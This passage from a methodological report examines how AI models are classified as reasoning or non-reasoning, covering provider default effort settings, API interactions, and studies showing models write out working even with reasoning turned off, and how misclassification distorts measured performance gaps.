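Defaults have changed as often as the controls. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers, states that OpenAI's models before GPT-5.1 reason at medium effort by default and do not accept the setting "none". GPT-5.1 accepts "none" and uses it by default. GPT-5.5 defaults to medium again but still accepts "none". GPT-6 Astra returns an error if "none" is selected.

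Anthropic's Opus models have moved in the same direction. Opus 4.8 thinks only if the caller asks it to, Opus 5 thinks unless the caller turns thinking off, and Opus 5.5 rejects any request to turn thinking off. The table below, from the current documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, shows how several models behave.

| Model | If the caller sends no setting | Can the caller turn reasoning off? |
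|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | off | yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | on | yes, at high effort or below |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | on | no |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | on | only the thinking before the first action, at high effort or below |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | on | yes, at high effort or below |
| GPT-5.5 | on (medium) | yes |
| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra | on (medium) | yes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | on (medium) | no |
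| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | on | no |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | on (high) | no |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | on (medium) | no, the lowest level is "low" |

Users can no longer turn off reasoning in the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but they still can in some of the smaller, cheaper ones. Versions within a family can also differ. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, lists "none" as a valid setting for GPT-6 Sol but not for GPT-6.1 Sol.

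Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, two of the strongest Chinese models, likewise always reason, and do so at maximum effort by default, according to the documentation of Tinfoil, a company that hosts open-weight models.

Google's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers* (2026) presents Carbon as the company's strongest model. ngrok's *Gemini 4 Carbon is in AI Gateway* (2026) calls it a reasoning model and describes a thinking level that callers pick for each request. A model can offer several thinking levels without letting callers turn thinking off, as Gemini 3.1 Pro does with its three.

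A model's default can also depend on where a customer buys it. According to Google's Gemini API documentation, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite does not think unless the caller sets a thinking budget. Google Cloud's page lists an automatic budget of up to 8,192 tokens for the same model. One page may be wrong, but an evaluator who relied on either without testing the model could misclassify it.

### What an effort setting changes

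Anthropic's effort setting works at least partly through the prompt. *Steering thinking* explains that the service writes the chosen effort level into the text the model reads. The page demonstrates this with a prompt cache, which lets the service reuse text it has already processed. In the example, the service reuses 3,546 cached tokens when the caller keeps the same effort level, but has to process them all again when the caller switches from medium to low, because the switch changes the prompt.

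Seen this way, an effort setting is similar to "Let's think step by step", except that the developer has trained the model to respond to it. The wording of a prompt can also affect how much the model thinks. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding" to get more thinking, and "Answer directly without deliberating" to get less. The second phrase is unreliable on the newest models. In Anthropic's tests, it did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

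Claude can skip thinking even at the highest effort level, particularly when it only has to process the result of a tool call. Google warns that even at its lowest level, "minimal", the model may still reason a little on complex tasks. A setting therefore changes how often and how long a model reasons, but an evaluator has to look at the response to find out whether and how much the model reasoned on a particular request.

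Effort settings can also control more than reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, the effort level affects how many files Claude reads, how much it checks its work, and how far it gets through a task before consulting the user. Comparing low and high effort in an agent test therefore partly measures the model's persistence.

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 shows the size of the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a model repairs real software bugs. At medium effort, Opus 4.5 matched the best score of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 76% fewer output tokens. At the highest effort, it scored 4.3 percentage points more than Sonnet with 48% fewer tokens. Opus therefore used about 2.2 times as many tokens at the highest effort as at medium (52% of Sonnet's total, compared with 24%) to gain 4.3 points.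 The figures combine thinking with the other work that effort controls.

### Settings that interfere with each other

An evaluator can switch reasoning off accidentally. Many agent tests require the model to reply with a tool call, such as a move in a game. Where Claude models accept that requirement, the response starts with the tool call and contains no thinking block, even if thinking is on. If a caller changes the thinking setting partway through a series of tool calls, the service turns thinking off for that request without returning an error.

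OpenAI's interfaces can cause a similar mistake. In the older Chat Completions interface, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can use tools only with effort set to "none". A laboratory whose test software still uses that interface will therefore test these models' tool use with reasoning off, although both reason by default.

Evaluators often set temperature to zero for every model to reduce random variation, but OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting from GPT-6 requests unless effort is "none". Turning reasoning on can therefore also change how the software picks tokens, so comparing a model with reasoning on and off may not hold everything else constant.

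Evaluators can catch most of these accidents by checking token counts. Anthropic's API now reports thinking tokens separately from the total. In one example in its documentation, 312 of 348 output tokens are thinking tokens. Evaluators who record the thinking-token count for every response can check whether the model reasoned, regardless of the settings.

### Sorting 42 models by what they do by default

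*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) classifies models by this kind of measurement. Akimitsu had first marked each model as reasoning-capable or not, but several of the "capable" models produced no reasoning tokens in pilot runs. The settings each model accepts did not distinguish the models either, since almost every current model accepts a reasoning setting.

The final version sorts models by default behaviour. Let $q_\theta(s)$ be the share of requests for which a checkpoint $\theta$ produces separate reasoning tokens under setting $s$, and let $s_0$ mean that the caller sends no reasoning setting. Akimitsu's three types then amount to this:

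- Type 1 reasons by default: $q_\theta(s_0) > 0$.
- Type 2 can reason but does not by default: $q_\theta(s_0) = 0$, but $q_\theta(s) > 0$ for some other setting.
- Type 3 has no reasoning mode: $q_\theta(s) = 0$ for every setting on offer.

Akimitsu classified each model using the provider's documentation and metadata from OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to the companies hosting the models. Four models were still unclear, so Akimitsu ran each one several times and looked for reasoning tokens. The full list has 42 models. Asterisks mark the four that Akimitsu classified but did not test, two because they served as graders and two because of cost.

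| Developer | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | none | Claude Haiku 4.5; Opus 4.1\*, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7; Sonnet 4, 4.5 and 4.6 | none |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 Pro\*, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano | none |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash Lite, 3.1 Pro\* and 3.5 Flash | Gemma 4 26B and 31B | Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite |
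| Alibaba | Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking, Qwen3.6 Plus, Qwen3.7 Max | none | Qwen3 235B Instruct, Qwen3 Coder 480B, Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct |
| DeepSeek | R1, V4 Flash, V4 Pro | V3.1, V3.2 | none |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent, Grok 4.3\* | Grok 4.20 | none |
| Others | GLM-5, Nemotron 3 Super | Mistral Medium 3.5 | none |
| Total (tested) | 20 (17) | 17 (16) | 5 (5) |

OpenAI's guide calls both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 reasoning models, but they belong to different types because OpenAI changed the default between the two releases. A list based on the reasoning label would group them together.

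A model's classification also depends on how the company packages it. Alibaba released Qwen3 Next 80B as two checkpoints, which appear as one Type 1 model and one Type 3 model. Anthropic put both modes into Claude Opus 4.7, which appears once, as Type 2. If Alibaba had kept its hybrid design and left thinking off by default, its two entries would have been a single Type 2 entry.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is a less clear fit for Type 1. Google says its default level is "minimal", which amounts to no thinking for most queries. The definition only requires some reasoning tokens by default, so Type 1 includes both this model, which rarely writes any, and R1, which writes pages of them. Type 1 also includes models whose reasoning callers can switch off, such as GPT-5.5, and models whose reasoning they can't, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

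Akimitsu notes that the types record only whether a model uses a separate channel for reasoning, and that a Type 2 or Type 3 model may still write out its working in the answer.

### Sixty economics problems

Akimitsu tested 38 of the models on sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer. Every problem also had a version with a red herring, a passage that looks relevant but does not affect the solution. Problems had a median length of 226 words, and the red herring added a median of 37. Akimitsu asked each version with and without the sentence "Provide a complete explanation", and repeated every request five times. That makes

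$$60 \times 2 \times 2 \times 38 \times 5 = 45{,}600$$

planned responses, of which 45,402 received a score. xAI's Grok 4.3 graded most of the answers against the verified ones. On a sample that Gemini 3.1 Pro graded again, the two agreed 97.6% of the time.

No request included a reasoning setting, so each model ran in its default mode. Conditions still differed between models, even with identical requests. Akimitsu set the temperature to zero throughout, but OpenAI's reasoning models do not support the setting and R1 ignores it. In the pilot, an 8,000-token output limit cut off Gemini 3.1 Pro on three of six attempts because its reasoning counted towards the limit. Akimitsu raised the limit to 32,000 tokens and avoided hosts that imposed much lower ones. One host of R1 stopped responses at about 4,000 tokens, which would have made R1 look worst on the problems where it reasons longest.

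| Type | Models | Correct, clean problems | Correct, with red herring | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reasons by default) | 17 | 0.665 | 0.551 | 11.4 | 17% |
| 2 (can, but does not by default) | 16 | 0.549 | 0.421 | 12.8 | 23% |
| 3 (no reasoning mode) | 5 | 0.443 | 0.304 | 13.9 | 31% |

Models that reasoned were more accurate, but the red herring lowered accuracy by a similar number of points for all three types. Akimitsu compared the drops using a regression that allowed for differences between models and between problems. The estimated drop was 1.4 points larger for Type 2 than for Type 1 (standard error 2.3), and 2.6 points larger for Type 3 than for Type 1 (standard error 3.0). A joint test detected no difference among the three types (p = 0.67).

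Akimitsu's heading for this finding, "Reasoning Ability Confers No Protection", overstates the result. The text below it more cautiously describes a null result, "not evidence that the types are alike". Based on the standard errors, the 95% interval for the difference runs from Type 3 models losing about 3.5 points less than Type 1 to losing about 9 points more. At the upper end, Type 3 models would lose around 20 points, against 11 for Type 1. With only five Type 3 models, the study could easily have missed a moderate protective effect.

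The comparison also depends on whether losses are measured in points or as a share of correct answers. Type 3 models lost only slightly more points than Type 1 models, but they had fewer correct answers to begin with, so they lost almost twice as large a share of them. A model that always fails a problem cannot do worse when the red herring appears, so weak models have less room to decline. Akimitsu found this pattern on problems that models rated as hard, and it probably affects the comparison between types as well. On this evidence, reasoning may offer some protection in relative terms, though Akimitsu did not test that directly.

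Reasoning did change how stable the answers were. Akimitsu scored each set of five repeated answers for consistency, starting at 1 and subtracting 0.2 for each change of answer. Adding the red herring lowered the score by 0.015 for Type 1 and raised it by about 0.017 for Type 3. Akimitsu concludes that models without a reasoning mode tend to settle on one wrong answer, while reasoning models switch between answers. The difference between types is statistically significant (p = 0.003) but small. The drop for Type 1 equals about one extra change of answer in every thirteen sets.

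### Three gaps from one set of scores

Type 2 models have a reasoning mode but did not use it, so in a two-group classification they could reasonably go in either group. The scores on the clean problems show how much this choice matters.

Suppose an evaluator puts every model with a reasoning mode in the reasoning group. Weighting the models equally, the average for that group is

$$\frac{17 \times 0.665 + 16 \times 0.549}{33} \approx 0.609$$

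and the five Type 3 models average 0.443. Now suppose the evaluator counts only models that reasoned in this test. The reasoning group is then Type 1, with 0.665, and the rest average

$$\frac{16 \times 0.549 + 5 \times 0.443}{21} \approx 0.524$$

A third evaluator might leave out Type 2 altogether and compare only the clear cases.

| Criterion | Reasoning group | Other group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
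| Has a reasoning mode | 0.609 (33 models) | 0.443 (5 models) | 17 points |
| Reasoned in this test | 0.665 (17 models) | 0.524 (21 models) | 14 points |
| Clear cases only | 0.665 (17 models) | 0.443 (5 models) | 22 points |

No model's score changes between the rows. Moving the 16 Type 2 models lowers the average of the first reasoning group and raises the average of the second comparison group.

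The 17-point gap is between models that have a reasoning mode and models that don't. Nearly half of the first group did no separate reasoning in the test, so the gap cannot be the effect of reasoning on these problems. Type 2 models beat Type 3 models by 10.6 points, although neither group produced reasoning tokens. Age may explain part of that difference, because two of the five Type 3 models are from the Gemini 2.0 generation, while Type 2 includes the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Type 2 models may also have benefited from their reasoning training even with the mode off, or shown more working in their answers.

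The 14-point gap is closer to the effect of reasoning because it separates models by whether they reasoned. But it still compares different models from different companies. Seven of the 16 Type 2 models tested are Claude models, and none of the Type 1 models are, so anything peculiar to Claude affects only one group. Newer models also reason by default more often. For example, DeepSeek's V3.2 is Type 2 and its V4 models are Type 1. Some of the advantage of reasoning in this test could therefore come from the models being newer.

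Running each Type 2 model twice, with reasoning on and off, would give a better estimate because the weights would be the same in both runs. Akimitsu's study does not include that comparison because it left every model on its default setting. An outside evaluator could not make the comparison for Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The nearest substitute is to compare low effort with high effort, which measures the effect of more reasoning but not the difference between some reasoning and none.

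## Reasoning by models labelled or set not to reason

Comparing a checkpoint's scores with its reasoning mode on and off measures the effect of reasoning only if the model stops reasoning when the mode is off. Many models instead write their working into the answer section, sometimes even when the prompt asks for the answer alone. Counting reasoning tokens misses this working because providers count it as ordinary output.

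### Requested and forced answers

Researchers usually measure how much written reasoning helps a model by comparing its accuracy when it works step by step with its accuracy when it answers directly. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, checked how 20 published comparisons had obtained the direct answer. Only four constrained it, so the model was free to reason first in the other 16.

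Ariel and colleagues then tested 29 open-weight models, with up to 35 billion parameters each, under three conditions:

1. Chain of thought: the prompt asks the model to think step by step before it answers.
2. Requested answer: the prompt asks for only the final answer, without any working.
3. Forced answer: the prompt is the same as for a requested answer, but the software writes the opening of the answer into the model's reply and lets the model add at most 16 tokens.

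The researchers turned off the reasoning mode of every model that had a switch for it. One question was what to multiply 10 by to divide it by 2/3. When prompted for only the answer, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 first explained that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, and reached 3/2 after 84 tokens. When the software forced an answer, the model wrote 10 × 3/2, which is wrong because the correct answer is only the multiplier. With chain of thought, it answered correctly after 218 tokens.

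Ariel and colleagues call a requested answer long if it exceeds 16 tokens, the limit for forced answers, and write $w$ for the share of a model's requested answers that are long. A long answer may contain no reasoning, so they had Claude Opus 5 check a sample of 2,525 answers for at least one step towards the answer that the question did not already state, such as a calculation or a deduction. The last column below is the product of the two results.

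| Test | Average $w$ | Long answers that contained reasoning | Long answers with reasoning, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43% | 63% | 27% |
| MATH500 | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language tasks) | 32% | 44% | 14% |

At most 1% of short answers contained reasoning. Most long answers without reasoning only restated the question or added similar text, so $w$ is an upper limit on how often a model reasons. The averages also hide large differences between models, with $w$ ranging from 0% to 100% on GSM8K.

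The working in these answers helped. On the MATH500 questions that received long requested answers, those answers were correct 38.0% of the time. Forcing an answer to the same questions cut accuracy to 17.7%, while chain of thought raised it to 46.9%. Models also gave long answers more often to harder questions, which suggests that whether they write out working depends partly on whether the question requires it.

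### Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off

Ariel and colleagues ran the same experiment on Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, with its reasoning mode off. Alibaba billed no reasoning tokens, so anyone checking the bill would have concluded that the model was not reasoning. But when told to give only the answer, Qwen4-Max wrote long responses to 79% of the 398 MATH500 questions with numeric answers. Opus 5 read 80 of its long responses to mathematics questions and found reasoning in all 80.

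Chain of thought raised Qwen4-Max's accuracy on MATH500 by 2.7 points compared with requested answers and by 16.0 points compared with forced answers. The model already wrote out working in most of the requested answers, so the 2.7-point gain understates how much it benefits from written working.

A short calculation connects the two figures. Let $C$, $R$ and $F$ be the model's accuracy with chain of thought, requested answers and forced answers. Use the subscript $L$ for questions that received a long requested answer and $S$ for those that received a short one. Chain-of-thought accuracy over all the questions is then

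$$C = wC_L + (1-w)C_S$$

Now assume that long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers to the same questions, and that short ones are as accurate as forced answers. This gives

$$R = wC_L + (1-w)F_S$$

and subtracting the second line from the first leaves

$$C - R = (1-w)(C_S - F_S)$$

The long answers cancel out because chain of thought adds nothing to them. If the gain on the remaining questions is about the same as the gain overall, then

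$$C - R \approx (1-w)(C - F)$$

For Qwen4-Max, this predicts a gain of (1 − 0.79) × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, over requested answers. The measured gain was 2.7 points (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9), so the spontaneous reasoning accounts for most of the difference between 2.7 and 16.0 points.

The assumptions hold only approximately. In the 29 smaller models, long requested answers on MATH500 were about nine points less accurate than chain-of-thought answers to the same questions. The last step also does not account for models' tendency to write more on harder questions. A version Ariel and colleagues tried, which used only the gain on questions with short answers, led to similar choices of which models should use chain of thought.

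### Which model gains more

Because $w$ differs so much between models, the choice of baseline can change which of two models seems to benefit more from written working. This happens with two of the larger models that Ariel and colleagues tested on GSM8K. The scores below count correct answers in any format.

| | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|
| $w$ | 41% | 0.3% |
| Requested answers correct | 56.4% | 56.5% |
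| Forced answers correct | 34.5% | 56.2% |
| Gain from chain of thought over requested answers | 38.8 points | 40.4 points |
| Gain from chain of thought over forced answers | 60.6 points | 40.6 points |
| Gain over forced answers × (1 − $w$) | 35.5 points | 40.5 points |

The two models seem equally good at answering directly until the software stops Llama from writing out its working. Measured against direct answers that were only requested, Mistral Large 3's gain is slightly larger than Llama's, but Llama's is far larger when measured against forced ones. Multiplying the gains by 1 − $w$ makes Mistral Large 3's the larger one again.

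Of the 406 pairs among the 29 models, 20% changed order in this way on GSM8K, 21% on MATH500 and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Changing the wording and layout of the prompt while keeping the same baseline reordered only 4% to 8% of pairs. The correction reduced the number of pairs in the wrong order from 84 to 24 on MATH500 and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K.

The correction failed on HotpotQA, a test whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. The baselines disagreed about 84 pairs, and after the correction 88 pairs were in the wrong order. Many of the correct answers are long names, so a long response is weak evidence of reasoning. Only 20% of answers over 16 tokens contained reasoning. Raising the threshold to 64 tokens didn't solve the problem, since only 13% of the answers that contained reasoning were that long. Chain of thought also added only 0.7 points for the median model, so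 very small differences were enough to change the order.

The baseline also affects whether stronger models appear to gain more from working step by step. On MATH500, each extra point of forced accuracy went with about 1.07 more points of gain over forced answers. With requested answers as the baseline, the figure was 0.03. Earlier studies may therefore disagree partly because they obtained direct answers in different ways.

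Comparisons between a model's own two modes have the same problem. Ariel and colleagues tested eight models with a switchable reasoning mode, seven of them from the Qwen family, on GSM8K. The models averaged 84.6% with the mode on. With it off, they averaged 56.6% on requested answers and 43.1% on forced ones, so the mode seems to add 28.0 or 41.5 points, depending on the baseline. An output limit cut off 11.4% of the responses with the mode on, which probably makes both gains too low. In 11 of the 28 pairs of models, the choice of baseline changed which model gained more from the mode.

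Forcing an answer can have side effects. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 36.2% on MATH500 when the prompt requested only the answer and 50.7% when the answer was forced. The model rarely wrote out working when asked for only the answer, so starting its reply evidently helped for some other reason. Ariel and colleagues recommend using the baseline that matches how people will run the model, and reporting $w$ with the result. On mathematics, 50 questions were enough to estimate $w$ closely.

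### How well models obey the off setting

In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models follow a setting not to reason. They used six models: three sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They turned thinking off in five of them and set Gemini, which has no off setting, to "minimal". GPT-5.5 then judged whether any text before the final answer contained an explicit reasoning step. On a sample of 600 outputs, five human annotators agreed with GPT-5.5's judgments 98.8% of the time on average.

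| Type of question | Reasoning with the mode off | Reasoning with the mode off and an instruction to answer without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.7% | 62.0% |

Lei and colleagues call this persistence "thinking inertia". The first column partly measures behaviour that the instructions allowed. In the example they print, the prompt for that condition asks only for the final answer in a box, so a model that showed its working broke no instruction. The off setting controls whether there is a separate reasoning section, so a model can comply with it and still reason in its answer. The second column is a fairer test of whether models follow instructions, and its 62% failure rate is still high.

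On open-ended mathematics, telling the five models with thinking fully off to answer without reasoning lowered their accuracy by about 15 points on average. Lei and colleagues also started the answer for four of the models, much as in the forced condition, and average accuracy fell from 83.8% to 32.8%.

With thinking off, Qwen3-32B wrote out reasoning more often for some question formats than for others, even when the mathematics was the same. Lei and colleagues took multiple-choice questions with numeric answers and rewrote them in two other formats. The model wrote out reasoning for 36.9% of the questions when it only had to say whether a proposed answer was correct, 87.0% when they were multiple choice, and 90.1% when it had to produce the number itself. An evaluator could therefore class the same model differently depending on the question format.

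A year earlier, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, compared Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off to the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B averaged 958 tokens per response and used words such as "wait" and "hmm" 646 times in total, while Qwen2.5 averaged 703 tokens and used none of these words. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning leaks into Qwen3's off mode, whereas Qwen2.5 answers without reasoning.

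The second half of that conclusion is doubtful. A model that uses 703 tokens on a mathematics problem almost certainly writes out some working. The prompt in Wang and colleagues' example even asks for step-by-step reasoning, so neither model was going against its instructions. Words like "wait" probably indicate a style that models pick up from long reasoning traces, and a model can work through a problem without using such words.

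In a more informative experiment, they fine-tuned three copies of the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 80,000 examples each. One was trained only on responses with thinking, one only on responses without it, and one on a mixture, with a control for switching between them. On MATH500, the copy trained only on direct responses averaged 430 tokens and scored 53.1%. The mixed copy, with thinking off, averaged 2,971 tokens, scored 77.4%, and used "wait" and similar words more than 64,000 times. Both copies started from the same weights, so the examples with thinking must have changed how the mixed copy behaved with thinking off.

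Developers can reduce this effect. Responses with the reasoning mode off became shorter when Wang and colleagues used more training data, raised the share of direct responses, or trained the model to reason before teaching it to switch modes. Their combined method cut the average off-mode response on MATH500 from 1,085 tokens to 585 without reducing accuracy. How much a model reasons with the mode off therefore depends partly on training choices that most developers don't disclose. The experiment also supports the suspicion that the two modes interfered with each other in Alibaba's hybrid models.

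### The case of Claude Opus 4.7

Akimitsu classed Claude Opus 4.7 as a model that can reason but does not by default, and checked this by asking it once for the sum of 2 and 2. The model used no reasoning tokens.

Yao (2026), in the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, made a different decision about the same model, Opus 4.7, and left it out of a comparison of models with reasoning off. The thesis tested how well models write programs together with proofs of correctness that a computer can check. With its default settings, Opus 4.7 spontaneously wrote an opening think tag in its visible answer, followed by what looked like raw working. One response ran to 35,601 characters and contained about 960 lines of false starts and corrections, ending with "Still stuck. OK submitting." just before the closing tag. Yao's prompt asked for the answer in a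 fixed format but didn't forbid other text.

The two findings are compatible. A model could answer 2 + 2 directly, since it needs no working, and still reason at length about a proof. The count of reasoning tokens also excludes any working in the visible answer, even inside think tags, and Akimitsu observes that the Claude Opus models write out their steps there. Whether Opus 4.7 is classed as a reasoning model at the same default setting therefore depends on the measure used, since its token count suggests that it is not and the tags in its output suggest that it is.

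Yao kept Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in the non-reasoning comparison, although both wrote out similar deliberation without tags. It made up 56.6% of Sonnet's output and 26.9% of Haiku's. GPT-5.4 wrote no visible deliberation and still solved the most problems, 24.6% compared with Sonnet's 14.7%. It isn't clear how much the deliberation helped Sonnet. Yao points out that the test software read only the first block of code in each response. Sonnet wrote more than one block in 53.9% of its responses, so the software often discarded its later corrections.

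In Lei and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 was just as terse with its reasoning mode off, mostly giving bare answers to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions even when the prompt told it to think step by step. Comparing Claude and GPT models with reasoning "off" may therefore mean comparing models that write out their working with models that don't.

### Sorting models by what they write

An evaluator could ignore labels, settings and token counts, and class a model as reasoning whenever it writes out working before its answer. This behavioural criterion needs no disclosure from the developer. It would class both Opus 4.7 on Yao's proofs and Qwen4-Max on MATH500 as reasoning. It is also cheap to apply, as Ariel and colleagues paid $12.64 to have Opus 5 read the whole sample.

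Nearly every model writes out working sometimes, however. In Akimitsu's economics test, 58% of responses contained an explanation when the prompt hadn't asked for one. A rule that counted any written working would put almost all models in one group, so an evaluator has to decide how much is enough. With length as the measure, the result depends heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold for a long answer | Average $w$ on GSM8K |
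|---|---|
| 8 tokens | 73% |
| 16 tokens | 43% |
| 32 tokens | 30% |
| 64 tokens | 21% |

On GSM8K, reading the answers explained the gap between requested and forced accuracy better than counting their tokens did. The share of answers in which Opus 5 found reasoning explained 66% of the variation between models in this gap, while $w$ explained 41%. But two human raters who labelled 150 of the answers didn't fully agree on what counts as reasoning (Cohen's κ = 0.67), and Opus 5 agreed with each of them about equally well.

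The prompt matters at least as much as the threshold. When Ariel and colleagues gave no instruction about working, the average $w$ on GSM8K was 100%. It was still 33% when they asked for the final answer and added "Do not show any working under any circumstances". Showing the models five example questions with only their answers was far more effective, cutting $w$ from 43.7% to 4.0%. The task matters too. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave long answers to 27% of questions on GSM8K, 11% on MATH500 and 3% on BIG-Bench Hard, so with a cut-off of 20% it would be a reasoning model only on GSM8K.

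The criterion also misses reasoning that never appears in the visible text. Akimitsu found that GPT-5.5 often used several hundred hidden reasoning tokens and then replied with a single word or number, even when the prompt asked for an explanation. Its visible answers alone would make it look less like a reasoning model than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with thinking off. Adding the provider's token count to the criterion fixes this case, but it would not help with a model like Coconut, which works in vectors, or with the mathematics that GPT-6 Astra can do without a chain of thought. Lei and colleagues therefore limit their claims to visible output.

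The results vary so much with the prompt and the task that the behavioural criterion is better suited to classifying runs than checkpoints. Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off and asked for only the answer, gives long answers to about 79% of numeric MATH500 questions, but the share could differ on another test or with a differently worded request.

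## What the choice of criterion does to comparisons

Leaderboards often have separate entries for the same model run with different settings. At the start of 2026, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*, which ranks models by people's votes, listed Claude Opus 4.5 fourth with a thinking budget of 32,000 tokens and fifth without thinking. A later edition, published after the site shortened its name to Arena, listed Claude Opus 4.6 first without thinking and third with it. Both editions also put effort levels in model names, as in "gpt-5.1-high". The research group Epoch AI does the same with entries such as "o4-mini (high)".

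Naming the setting lets readers see what produced a score, and giving one checkpoint two rows lets them compare settings with the same weights. But every extra row needs its own data. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an unreleased model needs at least 1,000 votes before its rating settles.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which covers puzzle tests, draws a line through one model's scores at different reasoning levels and calls the result a reasoning system. It reserves "Base LLMs" for single runs of standard models without extended reasoning, and gives GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 as examples. Both are finished chat models, whereas "base" usually means a model before post-training. Claude 3.7 also has a thinking mode, so the category can only describe how ARC Prize ran it. A separate ARC Prize article describes reasoning systems by their training, as models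 fine-tuned to imitate human reasoning traces. R1-Zero, which had no worked examples to imitate, would not fit that description.

The company Artificial Analysis uses a two-way label, and the label determines how it runs each model. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives these settings:

| | Non-reasoning models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 | 0.6, unless the developer recommends another |
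| Maximum output | 16,384 tokens | the most the developer allows |

The same document says all models are tested under "identical conditions," including temperature. Using different settings is defensible, since developers recommend them, but it means that a model's label affects how it is tested. The glossary in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* defines a model, an endpoint and several kinds of token, but not a reasoning model. When the company has no count of a model's average reasoning tokens, it assumes 2,000.

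### GPT-5.1 as a "standard" model

Research papers often label models in a single column of a table. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) lists GPT-5.1 as "standard" and GPT-5-mini as "compact reasoning". These labels are wrong as a classification of the models, because GPT-5.1 has a reasoning mode. They probably do describe how the models were run, since the paper reports a temperature but no effort setting, and Microsoft's reference page says that GPT-5-mini reasons by default and GPT-5.1 does not.

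The study tested how models revise their beliefs. Each conversation gave general rules about invented objects, then added facts that either supported a conclusion or defeated it. The researchers measured confirmation bias as accuracy on supporting facts minus accuracy on defeating ones. GPT-5.1 had the largest gap, at 94 points, because it gave up a conclusion in only 3.5% of cases where it should have.

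The study also ran Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, which gives a second estimate of what reasoning does to this bias.

| Comparison | Bias without reasoning | Bias with reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | 94 points | 67 points | 27 points |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 67 points | 1 point | 66 points |

Although GPT-5-mini reasoned, it was about as biased as Qwen3-32B with thinking off. Comparing only the two OpenAI models would have shown less than half the effect seen in the Qwen comparison. On a simpler task about categories and their members, the two estimates were nearly the same, at about 25 and 23 points.

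With thinking off, Qwen3-32B could not write out any working, because the prompt told models to output only the answer word and the software restricted what the open-weight models could write. The estimated 66-point difference would probably be smaller if the model had been free to do so.

### How misfiled models change a gap

A short derivation shows what labelling errors do to a comparison of averages. Let $R$ be the average score of models that reason and $N$ the average of models that don't, so the true gap is $\Delta = R - N$. Suppose a share $a$ of the reasoning group does not in fact reason, and a share $b$ of the other group does. If the misfiled models are typical of the kind they really belong to, the two group averages are

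$$(1-a)R + aN \qquad \text{and} \qquad bR + (1-b)N$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives the observed gap:

$$\Delta_{\text{obs}} = (1 - a - b)\,\Delta$$

For example, if reasoning models average 70 points and other models average 40, the true gap is 30 points. An evaluator might put only reasoning models in the reasoning group ($a = 0$), while a third of the models in the other group are in fact reasoning models ($b = 1/3$). The reasoning group still averages 70, but the other group averages $\tfrac13 \times 70 + \tfrac23 \times 40 = 50$. The evaluator therefore sees a gap of 20 points and underestimates the effect by a third.

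Errors in both directions add up. If $a$ and $b$ are each a quarter, the observed gap is half the true one. If $a + b = 1$, the observed gap is zero, and above 1 its sign reverses. An evaluator who knows both shares can correct the observed gap by dividing it by $1 - a - b$, but the margin of error grows by the same factor. In the example, a margin of 6 points around the observed 20 becomes 9 points around the corrected 30.

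The shares can also refer to responses instead of models. If every response in the reasoning group contains reasoning, and so does a share $w$ of the direct answers, the factor is $1 - w$. Ariel and colleagues used this correction for spontaneous reasoning.

The weak point is the assumption that misfiled models are typical. Without it, let $R$ and $N$ be the averages of the correctly filed models, $N_a$ the average of the non-reasoning models in the reasoning group, and $R_b$ the average of the reasoning models in the other group. Then

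$$\Delta_{\text{obs}} = (1-a-b)\,\Delta + a(N_a - N) - b(R_b - R)$$

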